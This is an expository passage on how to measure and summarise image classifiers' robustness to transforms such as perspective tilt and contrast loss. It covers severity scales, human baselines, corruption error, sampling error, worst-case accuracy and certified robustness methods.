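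A matched-error scale depends on the reference model's training. Even occasional contrast changes during training could let the model tolerate much lower values of α. Mintun and colleagues trained their own ImageNet models without colour jitter, a common augmentation that usually includes random contrast changes. A tester who sets a contrast scale should also leave it out of the reference model's training, and should publish the full training procedure.

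### When the reference model's weaknesses enter the scale

The choice of reference model can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a second reference model was trained on faded pictures. Like the first, it loses 10 points at a 30° tilt, but fading doesn't lower its accuracy by 10 points until α = 0.1. The table gives invented accuracies for two classifiers, P and Q, and their averages over the two transforms at the 10-point level.

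| | α = 0.26 | α = 0.1 | 30° tilt | Average with the ordinary reference | Average with the reference trained on faded pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 77% | 68% | 65% | 71% | 66.5% |
| Q | 72% | 48% | 74% | 73% | 61% |

Q looks more robust with the ordinary reference model, but P looks more robust with the one trained on faded pictures. Training the reference model on faded pictures stretches the contrast scale, which favours classifiers that are good at low contrast.

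Side effects of a transform can enter the scale in the same way. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, painted a uniform band 10 to 45 pixels wide around the edge of each picture. A network trained with DeepAugment was much more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but it made about 13% more errors on the bordered pictures. If a tester used the DeepAugment network as the reference for tilts that leave empty borders, the borders would add to its errors, and a smaller tilt would reach the 10-point level for a reason that has little to do with perspective.

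*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) argues that a robustness score for comparing architectures should not depend on a chosen reference model. A tester using a single transform can easily avoid one by plotting accuracy directly against α or the angle. To compare two transforms, the tester can use each classifier's own curves to find, for example, the contrast factor that lowers its accuracy as much as a 30° tilt does.

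This contrast factor gives the amount of fading that causes the same loss as the tilt. It is 0.26 for the ordinary reference model in the example. A classifier with a factor of 0.10 loses as much from the tilt as from much heavier fading, so it is weaker against tilt, relative to fading, than the reference model. Testers can compare any two classifiers this way without a reference model. But the factor describes only the balance between the two transforms, so a classifier that is poor at both can have the same factor as one that is good at both. The factor may also change with the angle, so a value measured at one angle may not hold at others.

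### Using a panel of reference models

Using several reference models limits the influence of any one of them. The tester finds the contrast factor that matches a given tilt for each model and uses the median for the scale. If the factors for a 30° tilt are 0.30, 0.27, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.10 across five models, the median is 0.26. It would stay the same if the outlying 0.10 were 0.20.

The members still differ by a factor of three, or 1.6 halvings of contrast. A tested classifier with a rate of 0.15 is within their range, so it is more sensitive to tilt, relative to contrast, than some members and less sensitive than others. Only a rate outside the range, such as 0.05, distinguishes a classifier from the whole panel. The tester should therefore publish the range along with the median.

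Real models also differ in how much the same corruption affects them. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representations, used accuracy drops to choose corruptions and a severity level from ImageNet-C. The drops were consistent across networks for only two of 19 corruptions, both types of noise. Saxena and colleagues found that different families of vision-language models had different weak points. On one set of questions, the share of mild corruptions that lowered a model's score by at most one point ranged from 64% to 90%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's results show the same problem with using a single reference model. When errors are scaled so that AlexNet's is 100 on every corruption, ResNet-50's are 57 for brightness, 71 for contrast and 85 for elastic distortion.

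An experiment by Laugros and colleagues suggests when to expect such disagreement. They trained otherwise identical networks, each on a different corruption, and tested whether training on one also helped with another. The overlapping score for two corruptions is 1 if training on each helps as much with the other as with itself, and 0 if training on neither helps with the other. The three kinds of noise in ImageNet-C overlapped strongly, and corruptions that damage texture, such as noise, blur and pixelation, also overlapped. The scores were very similar for two different architectures.

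Two transforms overlap if training that helps a model with one also helps it with the other. If the overlap is strong, severities that are equally hard for one model should be roughly equally hard for others. With no overlap, developers can improve a model on one transform alone, so the severities that match can differ almost arbitrarily from model to model. Tilt and contrast probably overlap little, because tilt moves edges and lower contrast weakens them. ImageNet-C doesn't include tilt, so its published scores can't be used to check this.

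Adding more models makes the median more stable but does not remove real differences between them. It also does not help if all the models share a weakness, for example from training on the same images. A panel that includes several architectures and training methods is more informative than a larger panel of nearly identical models.

### Setting the range by human performance

People can serve as a reference that does not depend on any network's training. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human performance to define the range of changes within which a classifier must not fail. They measure the change $v$ to each picture with a score based mainly on VIF, the measure of visual information from the previous section. They state two requirements.

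Correctness preservation requires that the classifier be at least as accurate on the changed pictures as on the originals, for all changes up to a human limit $t_c$:

$$P(f(x')=y \mid v \le t_c) \;\ge\; P(f(x)=y).$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the changed one and $y$ the correct label. Prediction preservation requires the classifier to keep its original answer, right or wrong, as often for changes up to a second limit, $t_p$, as it does when the pictures have hardly changed.

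To find the limits, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online. For each of eight transforms, including contrast, they made 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each picture, giving 80,000 answers, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Hu and colleagues sorted the pictures by $v$, smoothed the results, and set $t_c$ at the point where human accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. The limits ranged from 0.48 for random colour changes to 0.98 for defocus blur, and the limit for contrast was 0.77.

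None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. However, the requirement for correctness allows no loss of accuracy, so a classifier can fail by a very small margin. An ordinary ResNet-50 missed the requirement for Gaussian noise by less than half a percentage point. The comparison is most useful when the tester reports the size of the shortfall as well as whether the classifier passed.

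The limits also depend on the task, the size of the experiment and the type of picture. People can probably still recognize a car at a level of distortion where they could no longer name the dog breeds among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so a finer task should give lower limits. A larger experiment could detect smaller drops in human accuracy, which would also lower $t_c$. The correctness limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, and Hu and colleagues advise against reusing limits across such different collections. Within ImageNet, two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, gave results consistent with the full set.

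A tester can turn human limits into a severity scale by calling each limit 100%. For example, if people began to fail at a 60° tilt and at α = 0.05, both would have a severity of 100%. At 50%, a 30° tilt would match α = 0.22, which takes half as many halvings of contrast to reach as α = 0.05. To match these midpoints, the tester has to assume that difficulty rises evenly with angle and with the number of halvings. Measuring human accuracy at every level avoids this assumption and gives a matched-error scale with people as the reference.

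The experiments take less time than one might expect. Hu and colleagues calculate that viewing 5,000 changed pictures for 0.2 seconds each takes 1,000 seconds per transform, compared with about 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set. But this leaves out the time for answers, recruitment and checks on careless participants. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* puts a full experiment for one transform at about five and a half hours. It suggests first asking people whether they can tell two transforms apart, which takes about five minutes, and using the same human data for both if they cannot. This would not work for tilt and contrast, because anyone can tell them apart.

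Hu and colleagues' human experiment would also work for perspective, which they did not test and for which VIF is unsuitable. A tester could show people tilted pictures and group the answers by angle or corner displacement instead of by VIF. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018) recommends this kind of experiment for rotation, scale and occlusion. It reports a case in face detection where people and programs both had near-perfect overall scores, but curves over graded changes showed a clear gap between them.

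In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) measured how large a change to an image must be before people notice it. They showed observers an original and a distorted picture together, asked which was distorted, and set the threshold at 75% correct answers, halfway between guessing and certainty. They compared human thresholds for shifts, rotations, changes of size and changes in the colour of the light with the predictions of six image metrics, and none of the metrics matched people on all four. Such thresholds could mark the bottom of a severity scale, where a change first becomes visible, but people can still recognise objects well beyond that point.

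### Levels taken from the conditions of use

Developers who know where a classifier will run can base the levels on what its camera records there. To measure tilt, they can photograph a flat rectangle of known shape, such as a sign, at the positions where objects will appear. Its four corners give the homography, and with the focal length this gives the angle. To measure contrast, they can photograph a fixed black-and-white target over several months. If the white and black parts have pixel values $W$ and $B$ on a given day, and $W_0$ and $B_0$ on a clear day, the contrast factor is

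$$\alpha = \frac{W-B}{W_0-B_0}.$$

The tester then chooses strengths that are equally common. Suppose that one picture in ten has a tilt of at least 30° and one in ten has a contrast factor of 0.4 or less. Suppose also that one in a hundred reaches 45° and one in a hundred falls to 0.2. On the invented reference curves from the start of this section, the results would be:

| Share of pictures at least this extreme | Tilt | Points lost | Contrast factor | Points lost |
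|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30° | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 1% | 45° | 25 | 0.2 | 14 |

The levels are equally common but not equally hard, because how often a strength occurs depends on the site, while how much it lowers accuracy depends on the classifier. A camera high on a wall may record steep angles all day in steady light, while one at eye level on a foggy coast may record shallow angles in changing light. This system loses more accuracy to tilt than to low contrast, so its developer has more to gain from improving its response to tilt, but the difference does not show that tilt is generally harder for classifiers.

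Frequency alone does not determine which failures matter, since a mistake may be dangerous on the rarest pictures. Setting levels for tilt and contrast separately also misses combinations of the two. If the steepest views occur mainly at dusk, when contrast is low, the tester should measure how often steep views and low contrast occur together and apply both transforms to the same pictures.

Test photographs may already be hazy or taken at an angle, so the tester should choose clear, frontal ones. For contrast, the tester can instead match the final contrast recorded at the site rather than the contrast factor.

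Published benchmarks rarely have such measurements. Vinaykumar and Kamasani give the severity levels of their search-and-rescue benchmark in physical units where they can, but they chose the levels to run from mild to severe and claim no link to particular incidents. Hu and colleagues sampled each transform's strength uniformly, and note that the right distribution depends on the application, since heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. A general benchmark is meant for use in many settings, so its levels can't match everyone's conditions.

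### Which question each scale answers

| Scale | What equal levels have in common | Question it answers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture measurement | The same measured change to the picture | How does accuracy fall as the picture changes? | Metrics disagree about which tilt equals which contrast loss |
| One reference model | The same accuracy loss for that model | Is this classifier weaker against tilt, relative to contrast, than the reference model? | The reference model's training shapes the scale |
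| Panel of models | The median match among the members | Does this classifier's balance fall outside the range of other classifiers? | Members can disagree widely or share a weakness |
| Human performance | The point where people begin to fail, or the same loss of human accuracy | Does the classifier fail where people still succeed? | Each task and type of picture needs its own experiment |
| Conditions of use | The same frequency at a particular site | Which transform causes more errors at this site? | The levels apply only to that site and may differ in difficulty |

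## Measuring and summarising a performance curve

After choosing a transform and a scale for its strength, the tester measures accuracy at each strength and describes the resulting curve. Small decisions at this stage can change which of two classifiers scores higher, such as whether to save the altered pictures as JPEG files, or whether to plot accuracy against the strength or its square root.

### A test protocol

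The procedure below works for both tilt and contrast.

```
choose N test pictures at random, and record the seed
choose a list of strengths, from 0 up to the point of failure
choose a list of directions (for example 8 for tilt, 1 for contrast)

for each picture i with label y:
    for each strength s:
        for each direction d:
            z = resize, tilt and crop the photograph in one step
                (for a contrast test: resize, crop, then fade)
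            z = round z to 8 bits, and do not save it as a JPEG
            for each classifier f:
                answer[f,i,s,d]  = f(normalise(z))
                correct[f,i,s,d] = 1 if answer[f,i,s,d] is y, else 0

for each classifier f and strength s:
    A[f,s] = mean of correct[f,i,s,d] over all i and d
```

Every classifier receives the same altered picture, so random elements such as corner movements cannot favour any one classifier. Contrast changes come after cropping, because the mean grey should be that of the part of the photograph the classifier receives, and before normalisation, while pixel values still run from 0 to 255.

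Transform strengths given in pixels are hard to compare across classifiers with different input sizes. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) left one vision transformer out of a test with shifts of up to 16 pixels because its input size was different. Stating the strength as a share of the picture's width, as corner displacement does, avoids the problem.

To find the range, the tester can start with widely spaced strengths, such as tilts 15° apart or contrast halved at each step, and continue until accuracy is close to chance. The tester can then add strengths between any two neighbours where accuracy falls by more than about ten percentage points.

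A 30° tilt can bring any side of the picture towards the camera. Photographs usually have sky at the top and ground at the bottom, so tilting the top away may harm performance more or less than tilting it forward. Eight directions 45° apart cover the possibilities fairly well, and keeping their results separate shows whether direction matters.

The program should store each prediction, not only the totals. Ten thousand images at 12 strengths and 8 directions produce 960,000 predictions per classifier, which fit in a small file. The tester can later use that file to compute paired comparisons, prediction consistency and worst-case accuracy without running the classifier again.

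The instruction not to save JPEG files comes from experience with ImageNet-C, whose downloadable pictures are compressed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares those files with pictures altered in memory and passed straight to the classifier. The table gives the accuracy of two versions of the Inception v3 network on the contrast pictures.

| Contrast level | Ordinary training, in memory | Trained on noise, in memory | Ordinary training, saved files | Trained on noise, saved files |
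|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 63.9% |
| 2 | 63.4% | 60.6% | 55.6% | 57.3% |
| 3 | 53.9% | 47.6% | 42.0% | 42.4% |
| 4 | 30.7% | 17.3% | 16.2% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 2.1% |

At level 4, the ordinary network scores about half as high on the saved files as on the images in memory. At the first three levels, the ranking of the two networks also differs between saved files and images in memory. Training on noise seems to hurt when the only change is lower contrast, but it helps a little when compression adds faint patterns. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats contrast in memory and contrast on disk as two separate tests. A published contrast score is hard to interpret unless the paper states which test it used.

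### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A different random selection of test pictures would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For an accuracy $A$ measured on $N$ pictures it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}.$$

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 pictures and 0.2 points for the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The true accuracy lies within two standard errors of the measured accuracy about 95% of the time, so a test with 1,000 pictures has an uncertainty of nearly three points in each direction.

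A classifier that gets a picture wrong in one direction will often get it wrong in the others, so testing each picture in eight directions gives fewer than eight times as many independent results. If $N$ is the number of pictures, $k$ is the number of directions and $r$ is the correlation between two results for the same picture, the results are equivalent to $kN/(1+(k-1)r)$ independent ones. With 1,000 pictures, eight directions and $r = 0.6$, this is about 1,500 instead of 8,000, and the standard error is 1.2 points instead of 0.5. Adding pictures therefore reduces the error much faster than adding directions.

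Comparisons between classifiers can be far more precise than the separate accuracies suggest, provided that both classifiers see the same pictures. Suppose that A scores 71.5% and B scores 68.5% on the same 1,000 pictures. If the two results came from different pictures, the standard error of the three-point difference would be 2.0 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But most pictures are easy or hard for both classifiers and say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. Let A alone be right on $b = 60$ pictures and B alone on $c = 30$. The difference is $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error is

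$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}.$$

The same three points are now more than three standard errors, which is strong evidence that A is better at this strength.

In the saved contrast files, the network trained on noise leads by 0.41 points at level 3, measured on 50,000 pictures. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the lead is 0.31 points, so this lead alone is weak evidence. A paired comparison might show whether the lead is real, but it needs the networks' answers for individual pictures, which papers seldom publish. The leads at levels 1 and 2 are 1.4 and 1.7 points, too large to be sampling error.

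Sampling errors at neighbouring strengths are related because the same pictures produce every point of the curve, so an unusually easy selection raises the whole curve. The tester can use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of a summary such as the area under the curve. Each round draws $N$ pictures with replacement from the $N$ tested, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester keeps each picture's answers at all strengths together and recomputes the summary. After repeating this about a thousand times, the tester reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

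None of these calculations accounts for the randomness of training. Training the same architecture twice with different seeds produces two classifiers with somewhat different curves. Researchers therefore need to test several trained copies to support a claim about an architecture or training method, but not a claim about one finished classifier.

### What each summary leaves out

Two invented classifiers, C and D, show how much information a single-number summary can lose. On clean images and then at five increasing transform strengths, C's accuracy is 80, 76, 70, 60, 36 and 8%, and D's is 64, 63, 61, 56, 45 and 25%. In the formulas below, $A(s_j)$ is the accuracy at level $j$, $A(0)$ is the clean accuracy, and $E = 1 - A$ is the error.

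| Summary | How to compute it | C | D | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | $\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} A(s_j)$ | 50% | 50% | The levels at which the losses occur |
| Accuracy relative to clean | Mean accuracy divided by $A(0)$ | 62.5% | 78.1% | How accurate the classifier is |
| Area under the curve | Join the points with straight lines, divide the area by the width of the range | 57.2% | 53.9% | The levels at which the losses occur |
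| Threshold severity at 50% | First level at which $A$ falls to 50% | 3.42 | 3.55 | The curve on either side of that point |
| Slope | Best straight line through all six points | −14.0 points per level | −7.3 points per level | Whether accuracy falls steadily or suddenly |
| First drop | $(E(s_1) - E(0))/E(0)$ | 20% | 2.8% | Everything beyond the mildest level |

C and D have the same mean accuracy, although C is better at the first three levels and D at the last two. C has the larger area under its curve because the area includes the clean pictures, where C leads by 16 points. D does better on the other four measures. C is still the better choice for a user who expects mostly mild changes, because D's gentler slope comes largely from starting lower.

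Relative accuracy is especially prone to favouring poor classifiers. A classifier that scores 10% on clean pictures and 10% at every level of the transform has a relative accuracy of 100%. The first drop has the opposite bias because it divides the rise in error by the clean error. If an excellent classifier's error rises from 2% to 4%, its first drop is 100%, but if a poor classifier's error rises from 40% to 60%, its first drop is only 50%.

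Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) found this conflict in real systems in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*. They tested six models that answer questions about images, under 14 corruptions at five levels. LLaVA-13B had the highest mean accuracy, at 72.5% compared with only 65.7% for ViLT, but ViLT lost the smallest share of its clean accuracy, at 7.8% compared with 9.2% for LLaVA-13B.

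Ishmam and colleagues also combined five measures into one score: the first drop, the slope of the error, its range, its mean, and its mean rise above the clean error. They rescaled each measure so that the lowest value in the comparison became 0 and the highest became 1, then took a weighted average. ViLT was the most robust by this score. Because of the rescaling, a model's score depends on which other models are compared. For instance, including one very fragile model widens the range of slopes, which shrinks the differences between the other models' rescaled slopes and can change their order in the combined score.

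A comparison with people raises a further difficulty, because a classifier may be better than people at some severities and worse at others. Subtracting one area from the other would let the two cancel. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* keeps them apart. If $h(v)$ and $m(v)$ are the human and classifier curves over severity $v$, its first index is

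$$1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\; h(v) - m(v))\,dv}{\int_0^1 h(v)\,dv},$$

which equals 1 when the classifier matches or beats people everywhere. The second index is the share of the area under the classifier's curve that lies above the human curve.

### Corruption error and its reference model

Much of the literature reports corruption error, which Hendrycks and Dietterich defined for ImageNet-C. For a classifier $f$ and a corruption $c$,

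$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{Relative } CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

Papers usually multiply both by 100. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the first over all 15 corruptions.

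For a single corruption, the AlexNet sum is the same for every classifier, so corruption error ranks them as mean accuracy does. AlexNet affects the ranking only when the benchmark averages over several corruptions. AlexNet's mean error is about 1.5 times as high for contrast as for brightness, so a percentage point of error on brightness adds about 1.5 times as much to the mCE as a point on contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do, including an imaginary one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE a plain average of the errors.

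Relative corruption error can reverse the ranking of two classifiers even on a single corruption. On elastic distortion, ResNet-50 has a mean error of about 55% and AlexNet 64.6%, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 85. But ResNet-50's error rises by 31 points from a clean error of 23.9%, while AlexNet's rises by only 21 from 43.5%, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 146. AlexNet's error rises less because it already misclassifies many of the pictures that elastic distortion would otherwise have made it get wrong. A high relative score may therefore reflect real fragility or just high clean accuracy.

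Values from different papers may not be comparable. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) observe that research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. Fischer and Alemi took their AlexNet figures from another group's paper, and they report the plain average error alongside the mCE. The average is easier to check because it doesn't involve a second model.

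### Flips and consistency

Flip probability, like prediction consistency, needs no labels, but it compares neighbouring frames of a sequence instead of comparing each altered picture with the original. A set of $m$ sequences with $n$ frames each contains $m(n-1)$ neighbouring pairs. If the classifier gives different answers on $D$ of these pairs, its flip probability is

$$FP = \frac{D}{m(n-1)}.$$

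Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-18 changed its answer between 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames in the ImageNet-P sequences that gradually resize a picture. Dividing by AlexNet's 23.5% gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. They also defined a distance that measures how much a classifier's top five answers change rank, which detects instability before the top answer changes.

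Two classifiers with the same consistency can have very different flip probabilities. Over a sequence of 31 frames, suppose one classifier changes its answer once, halfway through, and another switches between two answers at every frame. Both agree with their first answer on half of the later frames, so both have a consistency of 50%, but their flip probabilities are 3.3% and 100%. Flip probability describes how steady a classifier would be on video, while consistency is the better guide to accuracy at a given tilt.

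Consistency also limits accuracy on the transformed pictures. If a classifier is right on 76% of clean pictures and gives the same answer on 90% of them after a tilt, its accuracy on the tilted pictures must lie between 66% and 86%. It is 66% if every changed answer was right before the tilt, and 86% if every changed answer becomes right. These limits are useful when a developer has thousands of unlabelled pictures from a site and a rough estimate of clean accuracy there.

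### Why the area depends on the axis

The area under a curve can favour either of two classifiers, depending on how the tester spaces the horizontal axis. Let the strength $s$ run from 0 to 1. Model A has an accuracy of 0.9 up to $s = 0.5$ and 0.2 beyond it, and model B has an accuracy of 0.6 throughout. The areas are

$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.55, \qquad \text{B: } 0.60.$$

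Now plot the same results against $t = \sqrt{s}$, which also runs from 0 to 1. Model A's fall moves to $t = \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, and its area becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.707 + 0.2 \times 0.293 \approx 0.69,$$

while B's area is still 0.60. B leads on the first axis and A on the second, although neither model has changed a single answer.

The reason becomes clear from the general formula. If $t = g(s)$ is any increasing, smooth change of axis, the area on the new axis is

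$$\int A(s)\, g'(s)\, ds.$$

Changing the axis therefore changes the weight given to each strength. The square root has the derivative $1/(2\sqrt{s})$, which is large for small $s$, so a square-root axis favours models that do well under mild transforms. In the example, A wins whenever the axis gives more than 4/7 of its length to strengths up to 0.5. Because the choice of axis decides how much each strength matters, it is better to weight strengths by how often they occur in use, if that is known, than to rely on an arbitrary axis.

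If one classifier's performance curve lies above another's at every transform strength, the area under it is larger however the strength axis is scaled. If the curves cross, the tester can give either classifier the larger area by stretching the part of the axis where that classifier leads. A claim that one classifier is more robust "by area" therefore doesn't depend on the axis scaling only if the curves don't cross within the tested range.

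Threshold severities avoid part of this problem. Suppose accuracy never rises with strength, and classifier P falls to 50% accuracy at strength $s_P$ and classifier Q at a higher strength $s_Q$. Any increasing rescaling $g$ of the strength axis preserves their order, so $g(s_P) < g(s_Q)$ and P still reaches 50% first. If accuracy rises in places, the same argument applies to the first point where each curve crosses 50%.

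Changing the scale used for transform strength preserves the order in which two classifiers fall to a given accuracy, but it can change how far apart they look. If P reaches 50% accuracy at a contrast factor of 0.2 and Q at 0.1, Q withstands one more halving of contrast, but on a linear scale the contrast removed is 80% for P and 90% for Q, which look nearly equal. The order can also depend on the accuracy chosen as the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, model A falls to it at $s = 0.5$ and model B never does. With a threshold of 0.8, B is below it even on clean pictures, while A stays above it until $s = 0.5$. Reporting results for two or three accuracy thresholds shows whether the order changes. If a classifier never falls to the threshold, the result is "beyond the tested range", and substituting the highest tested strength would understate its robustness.

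The argument applies to two classifiers under one transform. Comparing a threshold for tilt with a threshold for contrast still requires a severity scale.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

A performance curve gives the average result at each strength, so it cannot show whether the same pictures fail each time. For example, a classifier tested at ten angles might have 90% accuracy at every angle. If the same tenth of the pictures fails throughout, 90% of the pictures are classified correctly at all ten angles. If a different tenth fails at each angle, the curve is the same but no picture is classified correctly at all ten.

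Let $R$ be a range of parameters, such as all tilts up to 30°, and let $T_\theta$ be the transform with parameters $\theta$. Average accuracy over the range is the probability that the classifier is right for a random picture and a random $\theta$. Worst-case accuracy is

$$P_{(x,y)}\big( f(T_\theta(x)) = y \;\text{ for every } \theta \in R \big),$$

the share of pictures that the classifier gets right under every transform in the range. Because a wider range includes the narrower one, a curve of true worst-case accuracy against the size of the range can never rise.

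Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how far apart the two can be. They rotated pictures by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width. For the worst case, they tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 per picture, and counted a picture as correct only if the classifier was right on all of them. The table gives their ImageNet results for ResNet-50, a 2015 network, trained in three ways.

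| Test | Ordinary training | Training on random rotations and shifts | Training on the worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 76.0% | 66.0% | 76.1% |
| One random transform per picture | 63.4% | 68.6% | 73.2% |
| Worst of the 775 combinations | 31.4% | 32.9% | 52.8% |

Ordinary augmentation raised average accuracy by five points and worst-case accuracy by less than two, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by ten. The last column shows results for a stricter kind of augmentation, which drew ten random transforms of a picture at each training step and trained on the one with the highest loss. This raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering accuracy on clean pictures, but made training about six times slower.

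Ten random tries per picture lowered the ordinary network's accuracy to 47.8%, counting a picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly every time. The average accuracy on a single try was 63.4%, so if failures were spread over the pictures at random, only about 1% of pictures would be correct in all ten tries ($0.634^{10} \approx 0.01$). The actual figure is much higher, so failures are concentrated in a vulnerable group of pictures, while many others are safe under most transforms.

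Gradient search, the usual method for finding harmful pixel changes, worked poorly. It starts from random parameters and repeatedly moves them in the direction that increases the loss. After 200 steps it had lowered accuracy only to 63.1%, about as much as a single random transform did. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many small peaks, where the search gets stuck. For the same reason, they doubt that ManiFool, which also follows gradients, comes close to the worst case.

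A classifier may fail on a picture over several separate ranges of angles. For example, it may be right at 10°, wrong at 14° and right again at 20°. A tester therefore can't find a single picture's failure point by testing a strong tilt and then halving the interval, even when the average curve falls smoothly. Lost picture content was not the main cause of these failures, since the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy was only 15.4% when a black margin kept the whole photograph in view.

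A grid can miss harmful transforms between its points, so the worst-case accuracy it gives is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. The gap may be small, since *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found only slightly lower accuracy when it repeated some of its experiments with a finer grid of 7,500 transforms.

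The number of versions to test grows quickly with the number of parameters. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* combined nine horizontal shifts, nine vertical shifts and 31 angles, for 2,511 versions of each picture, and limited the test to 1,000 pictures. Vision transformers that divide a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels held up about as well as comparable ResNets, while those with patches of 32 by 32 pixels did worse. With 1,000 pictures, small differences between individual models could be sampling error. Contrast requires far fewer versions because it has only one parameter, while tilt has two, the angle and the direction.

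### Proving that no transform in a range causes an error

Guaranteed accuracy, also called certified accuracy, is the share of pictures for which the classifier has been proved right throughout the range. It is a lower limit on the true worst-case accuracy, since a proof can fail even when the classifier is right throughout the range. The true value lies between the guaranteed accuracy and the grid result.

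Sometimes a tester can prove a result by checking every case. If a program fades pictures towards a fixed mid-grey and rounds them to 8 bits, each of the 256 possible pixel values takes only a limited number of whole-number values as it fades. Any picture therefore has at most about 16,000 faded versions, and a tester can run the classifier on all of them. Rotation with unrounded pixel values produces infinitely many versions, so it needs another approach.

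Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, handle such cases with a system called DeepG. It covers combinations of rotation, shifting, shearing and scaling with a contrast and brightness change of the form $\alpha x + \beta$, but they do not list perspective among the transforms. DeepG finds lower and upper limits on each pixel's value that hold for every transform in the range. A separate program, the verifier, then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every picture within those limits.

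Simple limits, such as the lowest and highest value a pixel can take, are usually too loose for the verifier to succeed, because they allow combinations of pixel values that no rotation produces. DeepG uses sloping limits that follow the angle. Balunović and colleagues illustrate the method with one pixel of a handwritten digit, for rotations $\varphi$ between 0 and 45° (0.79 radians):

1. Compute the pixel's value at a few random angles. It falls from 0.98 at 0.1 radians to 0.44 at 0.7.
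2. Find the straight line that lies below all the sampled values and as close to them as possible. Here it is $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$.
3. Calculate how far the true value could drop below that line at any angle between the samples. The answer is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
4. Lower the line by both amounts, to $0.97 - 0.90\varphi$. The pixel's value now can't fall below it at any angle in the range.

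The upper limit works the same way. With more samples, the lines approach the tightest possible straight-line bounds, to within the chosen tolerance. Splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds further but gives the verifier more cases to prove.

Another family of methods gets its guarantee from voting. Engstrom and colleagues had already found that voting helps in practice. They had the ordinary ResNet-50 classify several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each picture, then took the most frequent answer. This raised worst-case accuracy on the grid from 31.4% to 40.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 76.0% to 73.2%. Combining voting with worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy to 56%. These results are still not guarantees, because the search didn't test the angles between grid points.

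Transformation-specific smoothing turns a vote of this kind into a proof by drawing the random strengths from a known distribution. Contrast is the easiest case, because successive fades add up when the tester measures them in halvings. Let the program change the contrast by a random number of halvings from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $p$ be the probability that the classifier then gives the winning answer. If someone has already faded the picture by $h$ halvings, the distribution merely shifts by $h$. The winning answer keeps more than half of the vote as long as

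$$|h| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the limit is 0.64 halvings, so the answer is safe for every contrast factor from 0.64 to 1.56.

The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, which needs hundreds or thousands of runs per picture, and it assumes that the program neither rounds nor clips the pixel values. The program can only estimate $p$. Even if all of 1,000 draws agree, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.993, which limits the guarantee to 1.23 halvings, or a contrast factor of 0.43. The mildest contrast level in ImageNet-C, a factor of 0.4, is just outside this limit. A larger $\sigma$ extends the limit only if the classifier still answers correctly under the stronger random changes.

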